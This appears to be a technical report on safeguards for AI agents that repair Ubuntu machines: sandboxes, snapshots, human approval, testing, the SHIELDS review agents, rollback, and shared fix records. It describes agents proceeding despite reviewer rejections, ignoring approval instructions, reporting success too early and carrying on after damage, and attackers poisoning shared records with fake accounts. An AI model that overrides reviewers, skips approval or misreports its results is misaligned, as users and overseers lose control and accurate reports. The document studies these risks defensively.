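
### Limited privileges

An agent can do most of its diagnosis from an ordinary account and use sudo only for the step that needs it. An administrator can also configure sudo to allow that account a few specific commands, such as restarting one service. This protects the rest of the system if the agent picks a bad command, but a permitted command can still do harm, for example by restarting the wrong service in the middle of the day.

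A sandbox limits the files and network connections a command can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found 41 that involved poorly fitting sandboxes. Some blocked legitimate work until users turned them off, and others left important files exposed.

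Repairing an operating system usually means changing files that a sandbox protects, so the agent can instead try the fix on a virtual copy of the machine, if one is available. Running the command there will show whether it breaks the package system, but the copy may not have the same hardware, network or fault.

### What a snapshot is worth

A snapshot is a saved state of the machine that the harness can restore later. Having one can make a fix worth trying when it otherwise wouldn't be, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

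Suppose a fix works with a probability of 0.7 and then saves 30 minutes. A failed attempt costs 5 minutes. Either way, there is a 1 percent chance that the command damages the system, which costs 2,400 minutes, or a working week. The expected gain is

0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 5 − 0.01 × 2,400 = 21 − 1.5 − 24 = −4.5 minutes

The agent shouldn't run this fix, even though it would probably work. If a snapshot can reverse the damage in 10 minutes, the result is

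21 − 1.5 − 0.01 × 10 = +19.4 minutes

Without the snapshot, the fix is worth trying only if the chance of damage is below 19.5 / 2,400, or about 0.8 percent. An agent is unlikely to know whether a command from a forum has a 0.5 or a 1 percent chance of damaging the machine, but the difference hardly matters with the snapshot.

Real snapshots don't reverse all damage, and the agent can add other checks. The next table keeps the same numbers but assumes that a snapshot reverses half of all damage. It also adds a command check with CARE's detection and false-alarm rates, and assumes that blocking a command does no harm except losing the chance of a fix.

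| Protection | Expected gain in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | −4.5 |
| Imperfect snapshot | +7.5 |
| Command check | +13.4 |
| Command check and imperfect snapshot | +16.3 |
| Snapshot that reverses all damage | +19.4 |

These figures leave out the time to make the snapshot, which can be short. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's environment after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench, it added 1 percent to the running time, compared with 20 percent for full snapshots. Most Terminal-Bench tasks don't change many files, so a large system upgrade might take longer to save.

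UbuntuWorld allowed only reversible actions, but taking a snapshot first makes many more commands reversible. Many Ubuntu machines can't take one without preparation, because the usual file system, ext4, has no snapshots of its own. Btrfs and ZFS do, but the disk must already use one of them. YoloFS works on top of an existing file system and supports the standard kernels of Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. On a rented cloud server, the provider can often save a copy of the whole disk.

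Restoring the whole disk also discards any work other people have done on the machine since the snapshot.

### Human approval

Many harnesses require a person to approve each command, but people often approve without reading. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97 percent of approval requests.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

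Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default in its own product. The testers weren't working on their own computers, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose server is at stake. The figures also don't include how many safe commands the check blocked. Still, the gap is large enough to show that human approval alone is a weak defence. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

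*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products show only the raw command on one line. A person asked to approve `python3 setup.py` would have to open the script to know what they are approving.

People pay more attention to plans. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons other than safety, but the difference suggests that a troubleshooting agent should ask for approval once per repair instead of once per command. It could show the diagnosis, the post the fix came from, the files that will change and whether a snapshot exists. For the DNS fix, it could explain that the command replaces `/etc/resolv.conf`, which is a link to a file that another program maintains.

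### Testing the result

In an Ubuntu Forums thread, *service systemd-resolved restart results in Temporary failure in name resolution*, a user fixed a server's name lookup by adding `nameserver 1.1.1.1` to `/etc/resolv.conf`. The fix worked until systemd-resolved restarted and overwrote the file. That left 127.0.0.53 as the only DNS server listed, and lookups failed again.

Systemd-resolved looks up names for other programs, which can reach it at 127.0.0.53 on the same machine. Arch Linux's copy of the *systemd-resolved.service* manual page lists four ways to set up `/etc/resolv.conf`. In the recommended setup, `/etc/resolv.conf` is a link to a file that systemd-resolved maintains, so the service will overwrite any edit. In another, a different program maintains `/etc/resolv.conf` and systemd-resolved only reads it, so systemd-resolved won't overwrite the edit.

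The agent therefore needs to repeat its test:

1. It looks up a name with `getent hosts archive.ubuntu.com`, which should print an address.
2. It restarts the service with `sudo systemctl restart systemd-resolved` and looks up the name again.
3. It restarts the machine, at a time that suits the user, and looks up the name once more.

The forum user's fix passes the first test and fails the second. An agent that stopped after the first test would report success, and the user would discover the fault at the next restart. The fault may appear soon. *OCI*, an Oracle support note, describes a DNS entry that had disappeared by the next day. According to the note, a reboot or the command `netplan apply` overwrites the file, whose first line is a warning not to edit it.

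A lasting fix puts the DNS server's address where systemd-resolved looks for it. The agent can set it for the whole system in `/etc/systemd/resolved.conf`, or for one connection through Netplan if the machine uses Netplan. The agent should then rerun all three tests.

Huawei Cloud's *What Can I Do If /etc/resolv.conf Is Restored* instead advises users to disable systemd-resolved first. This stops the service from overwriting the file, but it also disables its other functions, such as sending lookups for a company's internal names to the company's own DNS server. A test that only looks up `archive.ubuntu.com` would miss this loss, so the agent should also look up an internal name if the machine uses any.

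The agent can record the machine's state before the fix and compare it with the state afterwards. For example, `systemctl --failed` lists services that have failed, so a new name on the list is a reason to investigate. But no standard set of tests covers everything a fix might have broken.

### Separate agents for the fix and the review

SHIELDS combines several of these checks in one system. Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELDS*, built it to bring Linux machines into line with a US military security standard. A program called OpenSCAP scans the machine and reports each setting that breaks a rule. Four agents, all running on the same language model, then handle each finding:

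1. The triage agent decides whether the finding is safe to fix automatically. A fixed filter first excludes changes to disk partitions and file systems.
2. The remedy agent proposes a fix.
3. The review agent judges whether the fix would work, and the QA agent looks for risks to the rest of the system. If either objects, the remedy agent has to revise its plan.
4. If both approve, the remedy agent runs its commands and OpenSCAP checks the rule again. After a failure, the remedy agent gets the result and can try again, up to three attempts in total.

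The researchers tested six models on three virtual machines running Rocky Linux, another distribution. The table gives the percentage of findings fixed after three passes.

| Model | Small machine | Medium machine | Large machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.8 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Mercury 2 | 25.0 | 52.5 | 72.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.8 | 38.7 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.7 | 43.3 | 32.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 30.8 | 30.5 | 26.0 |
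| Trinity Large | 36.4 | 36.1 | 24.7 |

The results for the small machine are unreliable because each model had only 11 to 18 findings to fix. The large machine started with about 250 findings, but the percentages cover only 150 of them. The best run fixed 110, or about 44 percent of the original total. It fixed 98 of these on the first pass and only 12 on the other two passes. Hamara and colleagues suspect that the large machine had more easy findings than the small one, such as wrong file permissions.

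The experiment doesn't show how much the reviewers helped, because every run included them. The paper also doesn't report how many fixes broke something else. Since all four agents used the same model, a reviewer may have shared the misunderstanding that produced a bad plan.

The reviewers also had less power than the description suggests, because the remedy agent was prompted to go ahead with its best plan after three rejections. Someone adapting SHIELDS for Ubuntu repair should change that instruction, so that a third rejection stops the agent or sends the plan to a person.

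The repeated scan is the most useful part to copy, though it would be harder to do for a real fault. A security rule comes with a definite, ready-made test, but there is no such test for a user's report that the Wi-Fi keeps dropping out, so the agent may have to watch the connection for hours. SHIELDS also has no formal rollback yet, though Hamara and colleagues list it as future work.

### Rollback

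An agent should undo a failed fix before it tries the next one. Otherwise, changes from several attempts accumulate and can cause new faults or hide the original one.

Undoing changes by hand is unreliable. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a program in the wrong mode and overwrote six files it was supposed to preserve. It later made replacements that behaved the same way but had different contents from the originals, so it failed the task.

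One system saves the files in the agent's working folder at every step, along with the model's record of the conversation. When the agent gets stuck, it can return to an earlier step with a note about what went wrong. This raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 percent on 82 long engineering tasks, and from 78.7 to 83.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Rollback had to restore the files as well as the conversation. When Zhuang and colleagues restored only the conversation, the success rate on the engineering tasks fell to 43.9 percent, lower than with no rollback, presumably because the model's record no longer matched the files.

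In another test, a safety model reviewed each action in advance and rejected those it considered unsafe. GPT-5.4 did markedly worse with this review, while a smaller version did about the same either way. The tasks measured success rather than safety, so the review may have prevented some harm that the scores don't show. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on strict checks alone, since they can also stop the agent from finishing a repair.

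These gains may not fully carry over to a broken computer. In the engineering tasks, the agent learned after each attempt which requirement it had failed, but a real machine gives no such feedback. The system also restores only the working folder, while a repair to Ubuntu changes `/etc`, installed packages and running services. After restoring an old configuration file, the agent still has to restart any service that has the new settings in memory.

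A bad network change can cut the agent off from its own model and leave it unable to undo it. To guard against this, the command `netplan try` applies new network settings and restores the old ones after two minutes unless someone confirms them.

Rollback also depends on someone noticing the damage while the snapshot still exists. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent usually carried on as if nothing had happened. Most users noticed at once, but 10 percent noticed only later and 8 percent never did. A harness should therefore keep the snapshot for several days after a repair.

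Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40 percent described harm that nobody could fully repair. Many of the affected users had no backup, and a snapshot would have helped them. A snapshot can't undo a leak, so if a command may have sent a private key to someone else, the user has to replace the key.

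## Sites where agents record which fixes worked

An agent that uses a forum post to repair a server's name lookup, then tests the fix after a restart, learns things the post didn't contain, such as which release the fix works on and which step needed changing. It usually loses this knowledge when the session ends. Two services that appeared in 2026, Stack Overflow for Agents and Mozilla.ai's cq, let agents record it for other agents. By then, people were posting far fewer questions and answers themselves.

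### The fall in new questions

Stack Overflow's busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 new questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives later totals from Stack Exchange's public query tool:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

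For December 2025, Techzine gives 3,862 questions, Futurism's *Stack Underflow* gives 3,607 and PPC Land gives 3,314. The query tool leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count shrinks as people delete posts. The monthly count had fallen to 1,442 by July 2026. *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, puts it below 1,000 by late October.

The decline began before ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and was steepest afterward. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates its start to around 2014, although the yearly totals stayed above two million until 2017.

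The loss would matter less if the questions people stopped asking already had answers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study that partly supports this. The drop after ChatGPT's release was concentrated in common questions, and seven months later novel ones made up 40.9 percent of posts. But the total has since fallen much further. At 2023's average of about 65,700 questions a month, that share would be roughly 27,000 novel questions. In July 2026, the site received only 1,442 questions of any kind.

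Nobody appears to have published a recent monthly count of questions on Ask Ubuntu. The site gained about 2,200 questions a month between June 2017 and October 2021. The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each year fell by 94 percent between 2020 and 2025. If Ask Ubuntu had the same percentage drop, it received around 130 questions a month in 2025. This is a guess that anyone can check with the same query tool.

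The company that runs the Stack Exchange network, including Stack Overflow, replied in October 2026 that people still use its knowledge but reach it in other ways, such as through AI assistants trained on its posts. In its latest survey, which Stack Overflow (2026) says drew 30,903 responses, 64 percent of respondents said they visit the site less often for simple questions. The company adds that developers report asking more advanced questions and checking AI answers there.

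This is a good answer to the claim that the old posts have lost their value, but it doesn't address the supply of new ones. When an assistant solves a new Ubuntu fault in a private chat, no other agent can find the solution.

### Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow announced Stack Overflow for Agents in June 2026 as a beta. Agents use it through an API, and it works like this:

1. The agent searches the service before it starts unfamiliar work, or when it gets stuck.
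2. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post.
3. It shows the draft to the person it works for, who reviews it before publication.
4. Other agents and developers who face the same problem report whether the solution worked, what they had to change and under what conditions it worked.
5. The reports collect on the post, along with votes and replies. Readers see what others have tried, without one answer marked as correct.

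At launch there were three kinds of post. A question describes an unsolved problem and the attempts that failed. A "TIL" (today I learned) is a debugging note that gives the fault, the attempts, the fix and the root cause. A blueprint describes a design that works for many similar systems. PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, a podcast episode from December 2026, also mentions playbooks.

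In a debugging note about the `/etc/resolv.conf` fault, the agent could record why its first edit didn't last and which change solved the problem. An agent on another machine could then report that the same change worked on Ubuntu 24.04, or that Netplan overrode it.

It isn't clear how strictly the service enforces human approval. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that publication requires this approval. The company's announcement describes only an instruction in the skill file, which tells the agent how to use the service, and the agent can ignore that instruction.

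Each agent has a human owner, who claims it by signing in with a Stack Overflow account. The agent's contributions and accuracy affect the owner's reputation, the points that users build up on the site, so owners have a reason to care what their agents publish. Agents earn reputation mainly by checking other posts rather than writing new ones. An owner's points may be a poor measure of the agent's skill, since someone who earned them by answering JavaScript questions could own an agent with no knowledge of network drivers. Owners may not need much of a record to take part, as the announcement's sample agent belongs to the company's chief executive, who has 101 points.

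### Mozilla.ai's cq

Wilson proposed cq, an open standard that works with any model, in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (March 2026). An agent can query the store of records, propose a new one, confirm one that proved correct, or flag one that is wrong or out of date. Each record has a short summary, an explanation and a recommended action, followed by the conditions, the number of confirmations and the date of the latest confirmation.

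| | Stack Overflow for Agents | cq |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A service run by one company | Open-source software that others can run |
| Storage | The company's service | The user's machine, then an organisation's server |
| Public collection | In beta | Planned |
| Accountability | The agent owner's Stack Overflow account | The organisation that runs the agent |
| Evidence | Votes, replies and outcome reports | Confirmations, with more weight for independent organisations |

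In cq, a record stays in a database on the user's machine unless somebody nominates it for sharing. A person must then approve it before it reaches the organisation's shared store. According to cq's *Architecture* page, the current version does not include the public collection. Wilson expects companies, possibly including Mozilla.ai, to sell hosting and management for the private stores while the public one stays free.

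Local storage suits troubleshooting, because a repair record can easily contain host names or internal addresses. Automatic filters are supposed to catch personal data when the agent proposes the record. Wilson doesn't rely on reviewers to remove it, because people who read quickly miss it.

The two services also treat reputation differently. Stack Overflow presents the owner's reputation as a safeguard against bad posts. In cq's design, every record gets the same review regardless of its contributor's history, and each record identifies its contributor so that others can trace it.

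### What outcome reports add to votes

Unlike a vote, an outcome report can show that someone ran the command and on which release, and it can record failures.

Suppose ten agents try a fix on Ubuntu 24.04 and nine report success, while eight try it on 22.04 and only two do. The combined success rate is 11 out of 18, or 61 percent, which is too low for 24.04 and far too high for 22.04. An agent on 22.04 that sees the separate results should look for another fix. Even nine successes in ten tries are compatible with a true rate from about 60 to 98 percent, and an unusual fault may never get ten reports.

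How a service combines the reports matters too. In cq, a new record starts with a confidence score of 0.5. ttdonovan, a developer who compared cq with another tool, describes a rule that adds 0.1 for each confirmation and subtracts 0.15 for each flag. Suppose a fix works on 70 percent of machines and every agent reports its result. Ten reports would then change the score by

7 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.15 = +0.25

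Under this rule the score tends to keep rising as reports come in, up to whatever limit the software sets, even though the fix fails on three machines in ten. The same would happen with any fix that works more than 60 percent of the time. The rule may have changed since, but an agent shouldn't read such a score as the chance that a fix will work. The numbers of successes and failures on the agent's own release would be more useful.

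Wilson's proposal also lowers a record's confidence after 90 days without a new confirmation. This would help with advice like the old apt-key command. But it would also lower confidence in a correct fix for a rare fault on Ubuntu 16.04 if nobody had needed the fix for three months.

### When the reports are wrong

Agents can make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose each of five agents has a 30 percent chance of mistaking a failed fix for a successful one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If they all run the same model with the same inadequate test, the chance could be close to 30 percent.

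cq's developers try to deal with this by favouring varied evidence. In their design, confirmations from three agents at three independent organisations count for more than 800 from two organisations, and an agent can see which model families the confirmations came from. That should help, though models from different companies may have learned the same bad advice from the same forum posts. Stack Overflow's answer is that repeated checks and the owners' reputations will expose errors. Techstrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents* describes voting, testing and reputation checks that are meant to maintain quality as the number of posts grows. Neither operator has published a test of these safeguards.

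An agent can also report success too early. An edit to `/etc/resolv.conf`, for example, may stop working only after the agent's session has ended. Stack Overflow wants debugging notes to explain the root cause, which would make this mistake easier to spot, and cq lets a later agent flag the record. But neither the announcement nor *Architecture* requires an agent to run a standard test before it reports success. A human reviewer sees the agent's account of the repair and may have no way to check it. I think each report should list the tests and when the agent ran them, so that other agents can give less weight to a fix that nobody has tested after a restart.

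This could get worse if checking posts earns reputation on Stack Overflow for Agents, because owners would then gain from having their agents file many quick reports.

Someone could also use false accounts to inflate a record's score. Under the rule ttdonovan describes, five confirmations would raise a record from 0.5 to 1.0, and one person could supply them all from five accounts. Stack Overflow tries to prevent this by linking every agent to a person's account, but people can create new accounts, as the pytoileur attacker did. cq's design includes alerts for contributors who submit unusually many records, a requirement for varied confirmations, and human review before a record moves to a wider store.

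Wilson also discusses deposits that contributors would lose if their records proved bad. A rich company could accept those losses as the price of promoting its own product, a risk he calls "pay to pollute", so he gives deposits less weight than independent confirmations and human review. He suggests making it expensive to introduce a claim and cheap to confirm one, but cheap confirmations would help an attacker with many accounts. This is less of a problem inside a company, which knows who its users are, and would matter most in the public collection, which doesn't exist yet.

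Honest reports can mislead as well, because agents that test only for the error will truthfully report that a planted fix worked.

### Use and accuracy so far

Few usage figures are available. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that agent creation on the service rose to as much as ten times its earlier rate, helped by a ChatGPT plugin. It doesn't give the earlier rate or a source, so the increase could be from ten agents to a hundred. According to PHP Architect, agents use debugging notes and blueprints more than questions and answers.

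The *cq Skill* page in a directory of add-ons for agents showed 12 installations of cq and 1,100 stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like. People can install cq in other ways, so the number of users is probably higher than 12. Wilson's proposal includes an invented example of a record with 847 confirmations from 312 organisations. The first observation in that record is dated January 2025, more than a year before work on cq began, according to the project's announcement, *cq* (2026).

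The best evidence from cq itself is one case that its developer described in *Show HN*, a post to a programmers' forum. Claude Code kept using outdated versions of GitHub Actions, the ready-made steps in GitHub's automation system. After the developer pointed this out, Claude Code saved a record of the problem. Later, in another project, an agent with an OpenAI model found the record, checked GitHub for the current versions, used them and confirmed the record.

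The record was useful because the second agent learned from it what to check. A saved version number would soon have gone out of date. A record for Ubuntu could likewise include advice to find out which program manages `/etc/resolv.conf` before editing it, and that advice would stay valid longer than most individual commands.

I found no accuracy measurements for either service up to late 2026, only the operators' claims and examples. In the closest experiment, *SetupX*, stored fixes helped an agent set up projects, but those fixes came from the agent's own runs, so strangers could not add bad ones. A fair test of the new services would give the same agent the same faults with and without access to the shared records, and include some incorrect records.

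### Terms for reading Stack Exchange posts

Until these collections grow, agents will depend on the older posts. As PPC Land notes, those posts carry a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, in version 2.5, 3.0 or 4.0 depending on when the author contributed them. The licence allows commercial use, but anyone who publishes a copy or an adaptation must credit the author, and an adaptation must carry the same or a compatible licence.

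When an agent takes a command from an answer and runs it on its user's machine, it publishes nothing, so these conditions rarely affect the repair. They can apply if the agent copies the answer's explanation into a public record. It is simpler for the agent to describe its own tests in new words and link to the original post.

The licence doesn't oblige Stack Exchange to serve pages to every program. Its API has long had a default quota of 10,000 requests a day for a registered application. That is enough for one machine, but a thousand servers sharing a key would use it up with ten requests each. The `quota_remaining` field in responses gives the number of requests left, and a `backoff` field, which is sometimes included, gives the number of seconds to wait before calling the same method again. The harness should obey both, and save results so that a hundred machines with the same error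 don't all send the same query.

The site's terms of use and its `robots.txt` file, which lists the pages programs may fetch, can restrict automated reading of ordinary web pages even when the licence allows people to reuse the text. These rules can change, so the agent's operator should check them before using live search. If the site blocks a request, the agent should switch to the API or a stored copy rather than try to get around the block.

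Since 2024, Stack Exchange has asked people who download bulk copies of its posts to agree not to train large language models on them. Searching a copy for a fix isn't training, but an operator who also plans to train a model on the agent's logs should check whether those logs contain the posts.
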